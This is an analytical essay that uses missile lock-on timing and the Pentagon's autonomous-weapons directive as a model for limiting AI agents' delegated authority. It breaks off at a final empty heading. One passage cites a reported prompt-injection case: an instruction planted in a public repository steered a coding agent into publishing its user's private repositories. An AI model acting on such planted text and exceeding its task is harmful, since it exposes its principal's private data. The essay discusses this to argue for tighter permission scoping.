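# Lock-on before and after launch as a model for limiting the authority of AI agents

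## How guided weapons are aimed and how AI agents are authorized

Lock-on before launch (LOBL) and lock-on after launch (LOAL) are two ways of aiming a guided weapon. Both depend on the seeker, the sensor and processor in the weapon's nose that detect and follow a target. A seeker has locked on once it is continuously following one object, so that the weapon can steer by it. In LOBL, the seeker locks on before the weapon leaves the launcher, while in LOAL it locks on during flight.

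"Lock-on before launch" and "lock-on after launch" describe when a guided weapon locks onto its target. A similar distinction can also apply to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on somebody's behalf. A person may give an agent a particular thing to act on, or give it a description and let it find whatever fits.

### A shot with the lock before launch

The Javelin, a shoulder-fired anti-tank missile, uses lock-on before launch (LOBL). The gunner first scans the ground through the launch unit's sight, with the missile's seeker switched off. After detecting something warm against a cooler background, the gunner narrows the field of view to identify the object and decide whether to engage it. The gunner switches on the seeker only after making that decision, and the seeker's picture then appears in the eyepiece. This picture is less detailed than the sight's, but that hardly matters because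 the gunner has already identified the target.

To lock on, the gunner widens or narrows a set of flashing brackets in the seeker's picture until they frame the target, holding down a trigger until the flashing stops and the lines turn solid. Lockheed Martin, the maker, describes this step as the gunner placing a cursor over the selected target and the launch unit sending the lock signal to the missile. A different trigger fires the missile.

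After that the missile guides itself, so the gunner can take cover. The seeker keeps measuring the target's position, and the guidance electronics use those measurements to move the control fins. The missile covers roughly a kilometer every seven seconds, so a shot at the Block 1 model's limit of 2,500 meters lasts a little over 17 seconds.

A fire-and-forget weapon needs nothing from its operator once the trigger is pulled. A missile can be fire-and-forget whether it locks on before or after launch, though the term is easily confused with lock-on after launch. A Javelin gunner cannot steer the missile in flight, but can see the exact object that the seeker is following before firing.

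### A shot with the lock after launch

A LOAL shot usually starts with a sensor outside the missile. For example, a helicopter's radar or a spotter several kilometers away detects a vehicle and measures its position and, if it is moving, its velocity. The launcher passes these measurements, called the cue, to the missile in a step engineers call the handover. The missile then launches before its own seeker has detected anything.

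*Missile Development Trade Studies to Accomplish Long Range Engagements* (2000), by the Lockheed Martin engineers St. John and Hester, describes how a LOAL missile then flies toward the point where the target should be when the missile arrives. It navigates inertially, using gyroscopes and accelerometers to track its own motion from a known starting point. Once the missile is close enough for its seeker to detect a target, the seeker searches, an automatic routine finds the target in what the seeker detects, and the missile homes in just as a LOBL missile would. IEEE's overview *Missile Guidance* divides a flight into a boost phase, a midcourse phase that covers most of the distance, and a terminal phase. A LOAL missile relies on inertial navigation during midcourse and on its seeker during the terminal phase.

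A missile that locks on after launch can fly a long way before its seeker can acquire a target. St. John and Hester adapted a simulation of the Longbow, a radar-guided anti-tank missile, to test shots of 12, 15 and 18 kilometers with seekers that could acquire a target at 3, 5 or 7 kilometers. Depending on the shot and the seeker, the missile covers between 5 and 15 kilometers before it can acquire anything. Meanwhile the target may turn or speed up, and small errors in the original measurements grow. So when the seeker switches on, it has to search an area, called the acquisition basket, and it could lock onto anything inside. St. John and Hester write that such missions typically involve a known set of targets, such as military vehicles.

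In some LOAL launches, a person helps the missile find its target by pointing a laser at it, and the missile homes on the reflection. According to the US Army operator's manual *TM 1-1520-238-10*, a laser-guided Hellfire missile on the Apache helicopter can lock on before or after launch, depending only on whether the laser fires before or after the missile leaves.

### Why anyone locks after launch

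Lock-on before launch (LOBL) lets the shooter check the lock before firing. St. John and Hester call targeting with lock-on after launch (LOAL) "generally more difficult," so there must be some reason to use it anyway.

One is range. LOBL limits the shot to the distance at which the seeker can acquire the target, even if the motor could carry the missile farther, and LOAL removes that limit. With a small seeker that can acquire a tank at 5 kilometers, a missile that can fly 18 kilometers has a range of only 5 kilometers under LOBL.

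Another reason to lock on after launch is the shooter's safety. To lock on before launch, the seeker needs a clear line to the target, which also exposes the launcher to the target. St. John and Hester describe cases where the target is within the seeker's range but the threat is too great for the launcher to come into view. With lock-on after launch, a helicopter crew can stay behind a ridge and fire at a position someone else has reported, and may never see the target.

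Stealth aircraft carry their missiles in closed bays because weapons hanging under a wing make an aircraft easier to detect by radar. Inside a bay, a missile's seeker may have no view of the target. Army Recognition's *U.S. Navy Develops Compact AIM-9X Missiles for F-35 Fighter Jets* (2026) explains that after releasing an AIM-9X Sidewinder, a short-range air-to-air missile, the aircraft sends it updated target positions over a data link until the seeker can acquire the target. DOT&E's *AIM-9X Air-to-Air Missile Upgrade Block II*, a report from the Pentagon's office for operational testing, lists both the data link and lock-on after launch (LOAL) among the features of missiles already in service in 2020.

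St. John and Hester also consider LOAL preferable where targets are plentiful and the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when forces may fire, do not require anyone to confirm the target before launch. This case depends on permission rather than on a physical obstacle such as distance, a ridge or a bay door. A late lock is acceptable here because a commander has already decided that nobody needs to check the target first, so the timing of the lock is a question of authorization as well as engineering.

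### An AI agent's task

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, that carries out a task by taking actions with software tools. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) describe an agent as having a model, tools, credentials and an objective, and choosing which actions to take to achieve that objective.

Each action an agent takes is a tool call, such as deleting a file or sending a payment. A call names an operation and supplies its parameters (Muruaga, 2026, *Bounded Agents*). When an agent deletes a file, "delete" is the operation and the file's name is a parameter. The model proposes a call, ordinary software executes it, and the result is added to the text from which the model produces its next proposal. This repeats until the task is done. Nobody writes the sequence of calls in advance, and it can depend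 on what the agent reads during the task, including documents written by strangers.

The principal is the person or organization on whose behalf the agent acts. Security engineers also use the word for any identity that holds permissions, including the agent, but the older legal sense is more useful for asking who authorized what. Parkinson and colleagues define a permission as an authorized operation on a resource, so reading a folder and deleting it are two permissions. A credential, such as an access token, lets the agent use the permissions that someone has granted.

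In the running example, the instruction is a programmer's request that a coding assistant summarize the open issues (bug reports and requests) in one repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The grant is a common type of access token that the programmer gives the assistant. It opens about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every repository the programmer can reach. The assistant's tool calls need only two tools, both read-only, in a single repository. The effect is a summary on a screen, with the repository unchanged. If the programmer had asked the assistant to fix broken code, the effect would have been altered code.

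The assistant was instructed only to read the issues in one repository, but its token let it rewrite files in all of them. Parkinson and colleagues call this wider permission "effective authority", meaning everything that the agent can cause the system to do. They cite a case in which a malicious instruction in a public repository reportedly steered an agent into reading its user's private repositories and publishing them. A token limited to reading the one repository would have prevented the attack, but it would also have been useless for the programmer's next job, which involved writing code.

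*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) separates identity binding, which establishes who acts for whom, from delegation, which sets bounds on the authority that passes to the agent. In the GitHub case, it was clear whose assistant the agent was, but the bounds on its authority were too loose. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) defines delegated authority as a user's explicit permission for an agent to act on their behalf within a specific, limited scope. A token that opens every repository may give explicit permission, but it does little to limit the scope.

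A missile crew has no close equivalent of this split between instruction and access, because a gunner who frames a tank in the brackets chooses the target and sets what the missile will pursue in the same motion. An AI agent's principal can specify a task very precisely and still hand over a credential that allows far more than the task.

### Two instructions

Suppose the credentials stay the same and only the instruction changes. A principal clicks on a file and types "delete this file." The principal has seen the file, or at least its name. The agent has almost nothing to work out, because it needs only one tool call and the principal has already chosen the parameter.

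Suppose the principal types "delete the files we no longer need." No list of those files exists, so the agent has to look through the folders, check dates, perhaps open some documents, and form a working idea of what "need" means and who "we" are. It then issues delete calls for files that the principal may not have thought about in years or may never have known existed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which planning steps, retrieved documents, earlier tool outputs and parameters written by the model can all come between the original request and the action that matters.

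"Delete this file" is a named-object permission. It covers one identified thing, or a fixed list of things, so the agent doesn't have to find anything. "Delete the files we no longer need" is a descriptive permission, which covers whatever fits the description and leaves the agent to find the instances. A named-object permission resembles lock-on before launch, as with a Javelin, because a person has the object in view before anything irreversible begins. A descriptive permission resembles lock-on after launch, in which a missile is released toward an expected position and finds its target later.

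The comparison is imperfect, though. In St. John and Hester's account, a sensor had already detected a particular vehicle and somebody had decided to shoot at it before the LOAL missile left its launcher. But nobody has picked out the unneeded files when the agent starts work. Moving from "this file" to "the files we no longer need" changes both when the object is fixed and who picks it, and the two changes are easy to mistake for one.

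The law of war does not put munitions that lock on before launch and those that lock on after launch (LOAL) in separate legal categories, although popular accounts say it does. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09, which is department policy and not law, doesn't draw this line either. It classifies munitions by who selected the target, so it counts some LOAL munitions as semi-autonomous.

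If the moment of lock has no legal weight of its own, the case for applying it to software must rest on whether the comparison helps a principal decide what an agent may do. It may matter a good deal that the object of an action is fixed before the agent begins. Or the timing may be incidental, and what matters in the two instructions may be who chose the object or what the agent's credentials let it access.

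## The time of lock and the choice of target are separate questions

The encyclopedia article *Lock-on after launch* defines its subject by timing alone. A missile has the capability if it can lock onto a target after leaving its carrier. That definition doesn't specify who chose the target. It is easy to assume that a person chose if the lock comes before launch and that the missile chose if it comes afterward, partly because a Javelin gunner picks a tank and locks the seeker onto it within moments. Other weapons separate the choice of target from the lock.

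For any shot, we can ask when the seeker locks on and who picked the particular object it locks onto. There are real weapons that match every combination of answers, though one of the examples is a doubtful fit.

| | A person picked the particular target | Software picked or proposed the target |
|---|---|---|
| **Lock before launch** | Javelin missile | Apache helicopter's radar ranks targets, and the crew accepts one |
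| **Lock after launch** | Hellfire missile homing on a person's laser spot | Brimstone missile searching a set area; Harpy drone hunting for radars |

The entries are ways of using a weapon, because the same missile can belong in different boxes on different days.

### A laser spot that appears in mid-flight

A laser-guided Hellfire can lock on before or after launch, depending on when somebody turns on the laser it follows. The laser pulses at a set rate, which works as a code, and the seeker ignores lasers that pulse at other rates. Crews sometimes delay the laser because of low cloud or to give an enemy with laser detectors less time to react.

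Suppose the laser comes on ten seconds after launch. The seeker has nothing to follow until then, so it locks on after launch. But the person holding the laser has picked out a tank, and the seeker only has to find the spot of light, without recognizing the tank. It can mistakenly lock onto light scattered from dust or smoke, or even onto the laser itself, but that is a guidance failure and doesn't mean the missile has chosen a different target.

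The person with the laser may be in the helicopter that fires the missile or on a hillside some distance away. Lockheed Martin advertises a later version, the Hellfire II, as usable "autonomously or with remote designation." "Autonomously" here means that the launching aircraft provides its own laser. A crew member still has to aim it, so the word can mislead readers about who picks the target.

Locking on after launch gives a Hellfire's laser operator more control in one respect than a Javelin gunner has. The operator can move the laser spot from one vehicle to another nearby while the missile is in the air, and the missile will follow it, although this makes a miss more likely.

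### A missile that searches a box

Brimstone is a British anti-tank missile that shares the Hellfire's airframe but carries a radar seeker. The Washington think tank CSIS describes two ways of using the original version. In direct mode, the pilot designates a target before releasing the missile. In indirect mode, which is for targets beyond the aircraft's line of sight, the missile carries instructions to search a specific area, called a "kill box," and strike vehicles it finds there. Its radar produces detailed images, and recognition software evaluates them.

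*The Who, What, Where and When of Radar Targeting* (Alabaster and Lewis, 2005), a paper for a NATO workshop, describes a typical attack. The aircraft fires three missiles, which dive to about 300 meters and use their radars to follow the ground and scan for targets. Alabaster and Lewis estimate that the seeker can detect a tank from about 2 kilometers. According to the British website Think Defence, the guidance system can distinguish a main battle tank from a truck. The crew has therefore chosen an area and a type of vehicle, but no person has chosen the tank that the missile hits.

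When Britain reissued its requirement for Brimstone in 1992, it asked for a completely autonomous weapon. Think Defence traces the design to fears of facing far larger Warsaw Pact tank forces, whose strong air defenses would put every aircraft that came close at risk. In Iraq and Afghanistan, however, the rules of engagement called for a person in the loop, and the Royal Air Force lacked a small guided weapon that satisfied them. In 2007 it ordered a laser seeker to fit into its existing Brimstones, and the modified missile entered service in December 2008. The change cost about £10 million to develop, compared with £370 million for the original missile.

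The manufacturer's data sheet, MBDA (2017), still advertises an operator-in-the-loop capability "to meet restrictive rules of engagement." A later one, MBDA (2023), lists three modes: laser guidance, laser and radar together, and fire-and-forget. CSIS reports a 2013 test in which a newer Brimstone used laser guidance to acquire a vehicle moving at 70 miles per hour, then switched to its radar for the final approach. A person chose the vehicle with a laser, and the radar only had to track it.

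I take this history as good evidence that the two questions are separate in practice as well as in theory. Britain already had a missile that could find and destroy tanks, and it paid for a modification that let a person choose which one to attack.

Harpy goes further than Brimstone's indirect mode. It is an Israeli drone that flies around until its seeker detects transmissions from an enemy radar, then dives onto the source. Its maker, IAI (2025), calls it "fully autonomous" and advertises that users can launch it without knowing where the target is. A Brimstone crew would normally have some reason to think there were tanks in the kill box, whereas Harpy's users may know only that a radar might switch on somewhere in the area. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* dates the technology to the early 1990s and describes Harpy as arguably autonomous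 under the Pentagon's definition.

### A target that software proposes

The remaining combination is an early lock on a target that a person did not clearly choose. The Longbow radar on some Apache helicopters offers an example. Alabaster and Lewis explain that the crew is so busy that the radar has to do much of the sorting. It can classify 256 targets as tracked vehicles, wheeled vehicles, helicopters, airplanes or air defense units. It then ranks them and displays the 16 with the highest priority. The radar-guided version of the Hellfire can lock on before or after launch.

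Suppose an Apache crew takes the target at the top of the list, waits for the missile to lock, and fires. The missile locks before launch, as the Javelin does, but the Javelin gunner studied an object and decided what it was, while the Apache crew accepted an entry on a list. If the radar had detected its full set of 256 targets, it would have left 240 of them off the screen. The category "tracked vehicle" is also broad enough to include friendly tanks.

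How much this matters depends on how reliable the labels are and whether the crew can check them. Alabaster and Lewis reported in 2005 that radar recognition systems regularly classified 80 to 95 percent of targets correctly under favorable conditions, but did little better than chance in realistic battlefield conditions, with smoke, clutter, partly hidden vehicles or hatches left open. Those figures are two decades old and describe the field in general, so we can't infer from them how well an Apache's radar performs today. But they show why it matters whether a crew looks at the vehicle through a camera or sees only a symbol. Alabaster and Lewis also report that people in their field ask whether the "A" in ATR, the usual abbreviation for this technology, stands for "automatic" or "assisted".

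In a paper for the British nonprofit Article 36, Anna Turek proposes regulating sensor-based targeting systems even when nobody is using them in an autonomous mode. Her proposal makes sense if software can play a large part in choosing a target while a person still fires the weapon. Experiments can test whether operators actually scrutinize the software's suggestions.

The same doubt can arise after launch. Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the head of Anduril, an American weapons company, said that its Altius drone finds a possible target in flight and an operator then decides whether to attack. Knowing whether lock-on happens before or after launch is barely informative here, because the drone can circle and come home. The operator's approval of the attack matters more than the launch, which doesn't commit anyone to attacking.

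### That tank, or any tank

Who picked the target depends on whether the instruction was about a particular thing or about whatever fits a description. This older distinction comes from the philosophy of language.

The philosopher W. V. Quine illustrated the difference with the sentence "I want a sloop." The speaker may have seen a certain boat in the harbor and want that one. Or the speaker may want, in Quine's phrase, "mere relief from slooplessness," in which case any sloop will do. In lecture notes on Quine, Cohen (2008) shows how logic can separate the two. With ∃x for "there is some x such that" and ∧ for "and," they come out as:

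- **A particular sloop:** ∃x (x is a sloop ∧ I wish that I have x)
- **Any sloop:** I wish that ∃x (x is a sloop ∧ I have x)

In the first formula, a boat exists and the wish is about that boat. In the second, "there is some x" falls inside the wish, so the wish makes sense even if it isn't about a particular boat. Philosophers call the first reading *de re* ("about the thing") and the second *de dicto* ("about what is said"). Quine thought that verbs such as "want" have two senses, while Cohen observes that the formulas seem to differ only in where "there is" appears. Whichever account is right, orders are ambiguous in the same way. A commander may have a particular tank in mind and order the crew to hit it, or may order the crew to hit some tank without having a particular one in mind.

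A *de dicto* order makes sense even when nothing fits its description, whereas an order to attack "that tank" requires a tank to point at. People can hunt unicorns, and a Harpy can search an area that contains no radars.

Phrases beginning with "the" are harder, because they can work either way. *Reference and definite descriptions* (Donnellan, 1966) called the two uses referential and attributive. A speaker who uses a description attributively is talking about "whoever or whatever is the so-and-so" (quoted in *Donnellan*, Cohen, 2008). A speaker who uses it referentially already has something in mind and uses the description only to help the audience pick it out. The command "Bring me the book on the table" is referential if I want my own copy of a novel, so you should bring it even if it has slipped onto a chair. The command is attributive if I want the table cleared, and then a book on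 a chair is irrelevant.

Now consider three orders to a missile crew.

The order "Hit that tank," given while pointing at a vehicle, is *de re*. If the vehicle turns out to be a troop carrier, the commander misidentified it, but it is still the one the commander picked. A Javelin can carry out this order, and so can a laser-guided Hellfire that locks on after launch.

The order "Hit any tank in the valley" is *de dicto*. The commander may never have seen a tank there, and which one the missile hits depends on what its seeker finds. Brimstone's indirect mode carries out this kind of order.

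"Hit the lead tank of that column" could be either. The commander may have been watching one tank, believe that an important officer is inside, and mention its position so that the crew can find it. Or the commander may want to block the road and not care which tank is in front. Both readings pick out the same vehicle unless the column's order changes, for example because the leader breaks down and another tank passes it. A human crew might then guess the commander's purpose or radio back to check, but a missile programmed to strike the front vehicle will strike the new leader, even if the commander meant the old one.

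The ambiguity is a practical problem for anyone building a machine that takes instructions, and AI researchers noticed it long ago. *Donnellan's Distinction As An Adequacy Test For A Referring Model* (Kronfeld, 1988) uses the ambiguity to test an account of how descriptions refer.

Groups add another complication because their members can separate after the order is given. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The order was *de re* about the formation, since somebody had picked it out, but the drones now have to identify which individual tanks belonged to it. If they cannot, they may end up treating any nearby tank as a member, which in effect turns an order about a particular group into an order about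 a description.

### Target profiles

A seeker receives heat, sound, radio waves or pressure, and its software compares them with a stored pattern. It has no concept of an enemy tank. Article 36's podcast *Target profiles and labels* makes the same point about people, explaining that the machine detects a pattern someone has programmed it to label as a target, and that this pattern may be as crude as a weight of more than a few kilograms.

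Richard Moyes calls such a pattern a target profile, which Article 36's *Target profiles* (2019) defines as the set of conditions under which a system will apply force. A common profile for an anti-personnel mine is a weight of more than 10 kilograms on its pressure plate, and his example for an anti-vehicle mine is more than 150 kilograms. Some torpedoes use the sound of a ship, and some anti-armor weapons use the shape of a heat source.

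A profile only approximates what its user wants to hit. An anti-personnel mine may be intended for enemy soldiers, but a child or a goat can also weigh more than 10 kilograms. Moyes also considers a weapon that responds to the heat of vehicle engines. If it strikes one vehicle, and is equally likely to hit any vehicle in the valley that fits the profile, the chance of hitting a military one is *m*/(*m* + *c*), where *m* and *c* are the numbers of military and civilian vehicles that fit. Four tanks and 12 civilian trucks give a chance of one in four. If another four trucks drive in, the chance falls to one in five, even though the order and the weapon are the same. Moyes concludes that a commander needs to know everything that falls within the profile, including what nobody intends to attack.

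A narrower profile reduces this danger but misses real targets whose readings don't quite match. Moyes mentions the possibility of a system that recognizes the acoustic signatures of individual enemy ships, which hardly anything else would fit. Such a signature comes close to naming a ship, but it is still a description, so the weapon would attack anything that makes the right sound, including a good enough decoy.

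The profile also explains why two weapons that both lock on late can differ so much. A laser-guided Hellfire has a very simple profile, light pulsing at a certain rate, and a person makes one object fit it by shining a laser on it. Brimstone's indirect mode uses a profile that any number of vehicles may already fit, without anyone having looked at them.

Moyes's own classification is less helpful on this point. He separates weapons that apply force to a "where and when," such as artillery shells, from weapons that apply force to a "what," such as mines and certain guided missiles. Javelin doesn't fit neatly into either group because its gunner chooses the specific object the missile will follow. The gunner doesn't fix the place of impact, since the tank may drive off, and doesn't leave the missile to search for a type of object.

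### Which question matters for delegated authority

In these missiles, the scope of the delegated authority depends on who picks the target, not on the time of lock. A laser-guided Hellfire is permitted to strike one tank, which a person picked, whether it locks on before or after launch. A Brimstone in indirect mode also locks on after launch, but it picks the target itself, so the permission covers everything in the box that fits the profile.

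I think the same holds for AI agents. Suppose a principal puts a "delete" label on one file and asks an agent to remove the labeled file that evening. The agent finds the file hours later, but the principal chose it, much as a person with a laser chooses a tank for a Hellfire already in flight. The permission is still a named-object permission, provided nobody else can add labels. Now suppose the agent lists 200 files it classifies as unneeded, and the principal glances at the list and clicks "approve." Every file is fixed before any deletion begins, but the principal may not have considered most of them. That looks more like the Apache crew accepting the radar's ranking.

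An instruction to "delete the files we no longer need", with no list to approve, resembles Brimstone's kill box but may be looser. The missile's users can find out in advance what its target profile covers. The agent may work out what "need" means only as it reads through the folders, after the principal has approved the instruction. Moyes would prohibit weapons that change their own target profiles in use, on the grounds that a commander can't judge beforehand what such a weapon will attack.

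Timing is still a useful clue. A weapon can select its own target in flight only if it locks on in flight, so a late lock is a good reason to ask what will determine the target. The late lock may be harmless if the weapon will follow a mark that a person has placed on one object, but if it will match a description, somebody needs to find out what else fits that description. With a delay, the two readings of an order like "hit the lead tank" may also come to refer to different tanks, which is unlikely when the order and the lock are seconds apart.

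An early lock shows only that a person had the chance to examine the object before anything irreversible happened, not that anyone did. A Javelin gunner has to look at the object to aim, but an Apache crew can fire at the top symbol on the list without ever looking at the vehicle.

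## Where DoD Directive 3000.09 draws its line

Directive 3000.09 sorts weapons into classes by who selects the target, and a weapon's class determines how much scrutiny it gets before the US military can develop it and put it into service. The directive doesn't ban any type of weapon. The current version took effect in January 2023 and replaced one from November 2012, which also classified weapons by who selects the target.

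### What counts as selecting a target

The Department of Defense calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. Some autonomous weapons are also operator-supervised, meaning people can stop an attack before it causes unacceptable damage. An example would be a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles. A sailor can switch it off, but the gun is still autonomous because its software picks which missile to shoot at and fires without a sailor's approval.

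A semi-autonomous weapon system "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Selecting a target or group means identifying it for engagement.

A specific target group is a discrete set of potential targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or flotilla of ships. A general class or type of target doesn't qualify, even one as narrow as "a particular model of tank." So an operator can select the six tanks parked by a certain bridge, but specifying "every T-72 in the province" doesn't count as selecting a target group.

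The word "particular" appears on both sides of this line. A particular formation consists of actual vehicles that somebody has found, so an order about it is *de re* and compatible with a semi-autonomous weapon. A particular model is a description that any number of vehicles may fit, so an order about it is *de dicto* and incompatible with such a weapon.

In a semi-autonomous weapon, software may acquire, track and identify potential targets, bring them to the operator's attention, time the shot and guide the weapon to the target, as long as the operator keeps control over the decision to select targets. The directive's list of permitted functions includes prioritizing selected targets, but it doesn't mention ranking candidates before anyone has chosen, as the Apache's radar does. The list isn't exhaustive, so such a radar is probably acceptable if the crew makes the choice. The directive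 doesn't specify how closely the crew must look before accepting the radar's suggestion.

The directive defines autonomous weapons by what they can do and semi-autonomous weapons by what someone intends them to do, so the two definitions seem to overlap. A drone that can hunt tanks alone, but whose crews approve every target, seems to meet both. Whether it needs senior review depends on intention, because a semi-autonomous weapon avoids that review only if no one intends it to function autonomously in any mode.

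Disputes about a weapon's class can therefore become disputes about how people used it. Just Security gives the example of the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that appeared in Libya's civil war. Its manufacturer, STM, says a human operator performs its precision strikes. But forces in Libya reportedly used it to find and attack convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator, and some analysts concluded that it was fully autonomous. STM disputes this. Examining the drone would show its capabilities but not how forces in Libya used it.

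### The clause on lock-on after launch

The directive mentions lock-on only in its glossary entry for semi-autonomous weapons. The entry includes "fire and forget" and lock-on-after-launch (LOAL) homing munitions that rely on tactics, techniques and procedures to "maximize the probability that the only targets within the seeker's acquisition basket" are ones an operator has selected. The condition concerns which targets are in the basket when the seeker switches on.

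Suppose a scout reports a tank behind a ridge, and a helicopter crew fires a LOAL missile at it. The missile will home on whatever matches its stored pattern, and may have no way to check that this is the tank the scout saw. To make sure it is, the crew can insist on a recent position report, fire from close enough that the tank can't travel far, and wait if other vehicles are nearby. If there is only one tank in the basket, the missile has no other tank to home on, so a person's selection determines what it hits.

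Now suppose the same crew fires the same missile into a valley where they expect tanks but haven't found any. The missile still locks on after launch, but no operator has selected an individual target or a specific group, so the missile selects the target itself. Its class under the directive therefore depends partly on what the crew knows and does, and an engineer couldn't always determine it by examining the missile alone.

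Procedures can maximize a probability and still leave it low. One crew might fire in empty desert, where good procedures give a 99 percent chance that the basket contains only the selected tank. Another might fire near a busy front line, where the best available procedures give 60 percent. Both crews would have maximized the probability. Under the directive's definition of "failure," minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives, and doesn't mean never engaging targets. If "maximize" works the same way, the second crew doesn't have to hold fire just because that would avoid the risk, and the people who write the procedures decide how much risk is acceptable.

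The clause also refers only to "targets" in the basket. A civilian truck isn't a target in the usual military sense, so a basket with one selected tank and a dozen trucks arguably satisfies the wording, even if the missile might mistake a truck for a tank. Other provisions have to protect the trucks. Striking one would be an "unintended engagement," and the directive requires designers to minimize the probability and consequences of failures that lead to such engagements.

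A laser-guided Hellfire doesn't need this clause. The directive doesn't apply to munitions that an operator guides manually, and it gives laser-guided munitions as an example. Missiles that all lock on after launch can therefore get three different treatments:

- **A laser-guided Hellfire** is outside the directive.
- **A missile fired at one reported tank**, with procedures that keep other targets out of the basket, is semi-autonomous.
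- **A missile sent to search a kill box for any tank**, as Brimstone can, would be autonomous if the US military used it that way.

### Which weapons need senior approval

Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the weapons are fielded for operational use. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

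Before development, the officials review the design and plans, checking that the weapon will let commanders exercise appropriate judgment, that its logic for selecting and engaging targets accounts for risks to non-targets, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. Before fielding, tests must have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, including possible enemy actions, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. If the weapon's algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures later change beyond what the officials approved, the weapon must go through both reviews again.

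A semi-autonomous weapon doesn't need senior review, which means the under secretaries and the vice chairman don't have to approve it. It still needs testing and a legal review, and officials are supposed to document why it is exempt, once before development and again before fielding. So for some LOAL missiles, the procedures that crews will follow help determine whether the weapon gets senior review. The directive makes combatant commanders, the senior officers who direct US operations, responsible for ensuring that nobody uses an exempt weapon outside its exemption without specific approval.

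Some autonomous weapons are also exempt from senior review. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt when they defend a base or a crewed vehicle against attacks that are urgent or overwhelming in number, or when they defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels. In both cases, they may select only materiel targets, meaning equipment rather than people. Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some electronic jamming, are exempt as well. The directive doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons that select people as targets, but these exemptions don't cover them.

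In cases of "urgent military need," any one of the reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. Congress has tried to keep track of the directive and its use through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy law. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the 2024 act requires the Pentagon to brief congressional committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The 2025 act requires annual reports, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The 2026 act requires written notice of each waiver within 30 days, including the reason and the expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues recommend another notice when a waiver runs longer than expected, because an "urgent" exception could otherwise last for years without prompting scrutiny.

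### Limits on time, area and judgment

Semi-autonomous weapons don't need senior review, but the directive's general rules still apply to them. Both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must complete engagements within a time frame and geographic area consistent with what the commander and operator intend. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get more input from its operator before continuing.

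If a commander approves an attack on a column near a bridge at noon, the weapon shouldn't still be looking for a target at dusk, 10 miles away. But the commander's intentions set the limits on time and area, and those limits can be wide. A week-long search of a whole coastline doesn't break the rule if the commander intended it.

Both classes must also allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," a phrase the directive doesn't define. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, cited by Basumallik and colleagues, explains that it doesn't require manual control of the weapon. A person may assess the operational environment and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously. Just Security reports that the United States told the UN in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment changes with the environment. Autonomous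 weapons can meet this standard, so it doesn't separate the classes, which differ in target selection.

### What the directive leaves out

The directive doesn't apply to cyberspace capabilities, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions, mines, unexploded ordnance, or systems that aren't weapon systems.

The directive excludes mines, even though an anti-vehicle mine comes close to the definition of an autonomous weapon. Such a mine engages whatever sets it off, with no further intervention by anyone. The exclusions evidently aren't based on how much a device does on its own.

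The directive doesn't cover AI agents either. An assistant that deletes a company's files isn't a weapon system. The closest military counterpart to the agents companies use would be one that broke into an enemy's network and chose which machines to disable, and even that would probably fall under the exclusion for cyberspace capabilities. So the directive can't serve as a precedent for governing software agents. Anyone who applies its definitions to them is borrowing an idea about target selection and has to show separately that the idea works for files and payments.

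### What changed in 2023

The 2012 version of the directive had the same basic classes and almost the same clause on LOAL munitions. It differed mostly in the surrounding rules.

| Provision | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Target selection | The "determination" that a target is to be engaged | The "identification" of a target for engagement |
| Specific target group | No definition | A discrete group, not a class or type |
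| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not start selecting their own targets | No separate rule |
| Exempt supervised defenses | May not select humans as targets | May select only materiel targets |
| Waiver | Cannot cover the legal review | No stated exception for the legal review |
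| Systems that aren't weapons | No explicit exclusion | Explicit exclusion |

The definition of "specific target group" is probably the most useful addition. Under the 2012 text, someone could have argued that all enemy tanks of one model were a specific target group, so a missile that searched for any of them would still have counted as semi-autonomous.

The new definition of target selection is less helpful, because identifying a tank can be a matter of recognition, whereas determining that it is to be engaged is a decision. A LOAL seeker doesn't decide that the scout's tank should be attacked, but in some sense it does identify the tank, so the 2023 wording makes it easier to argue that the seeker is selecting a target. The Pentagon can hardly have intended this, since it kept the clause that counts such munitions as semi-autonomous.

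The 2012 rule on lost communications mattered most for drones, because an enemy can jam the link to the operator. Just Security describes Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, in which operators selected target groups on their screens. If the drones lost the radio signal, they could continue, using their own computer vision to identify and prioritize targets. Under the 2012 rule, an American version of these drones would have had to be designed to attack only targets the operators had already selected. A drone that moved on to new targets when jammed would still not fit well within the 2023 definition of semi-autonomous, but that definition depends on what people intend, while the 2012 rule explicitly restricted the design.

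The change to the waiver may make little practical difference. Another paragraph of the 2023 directive still requires the military departments to conduct legal reviews, and the waiver doesn't mention that paragraph.

### Is "semi-autonomous" a loophole?

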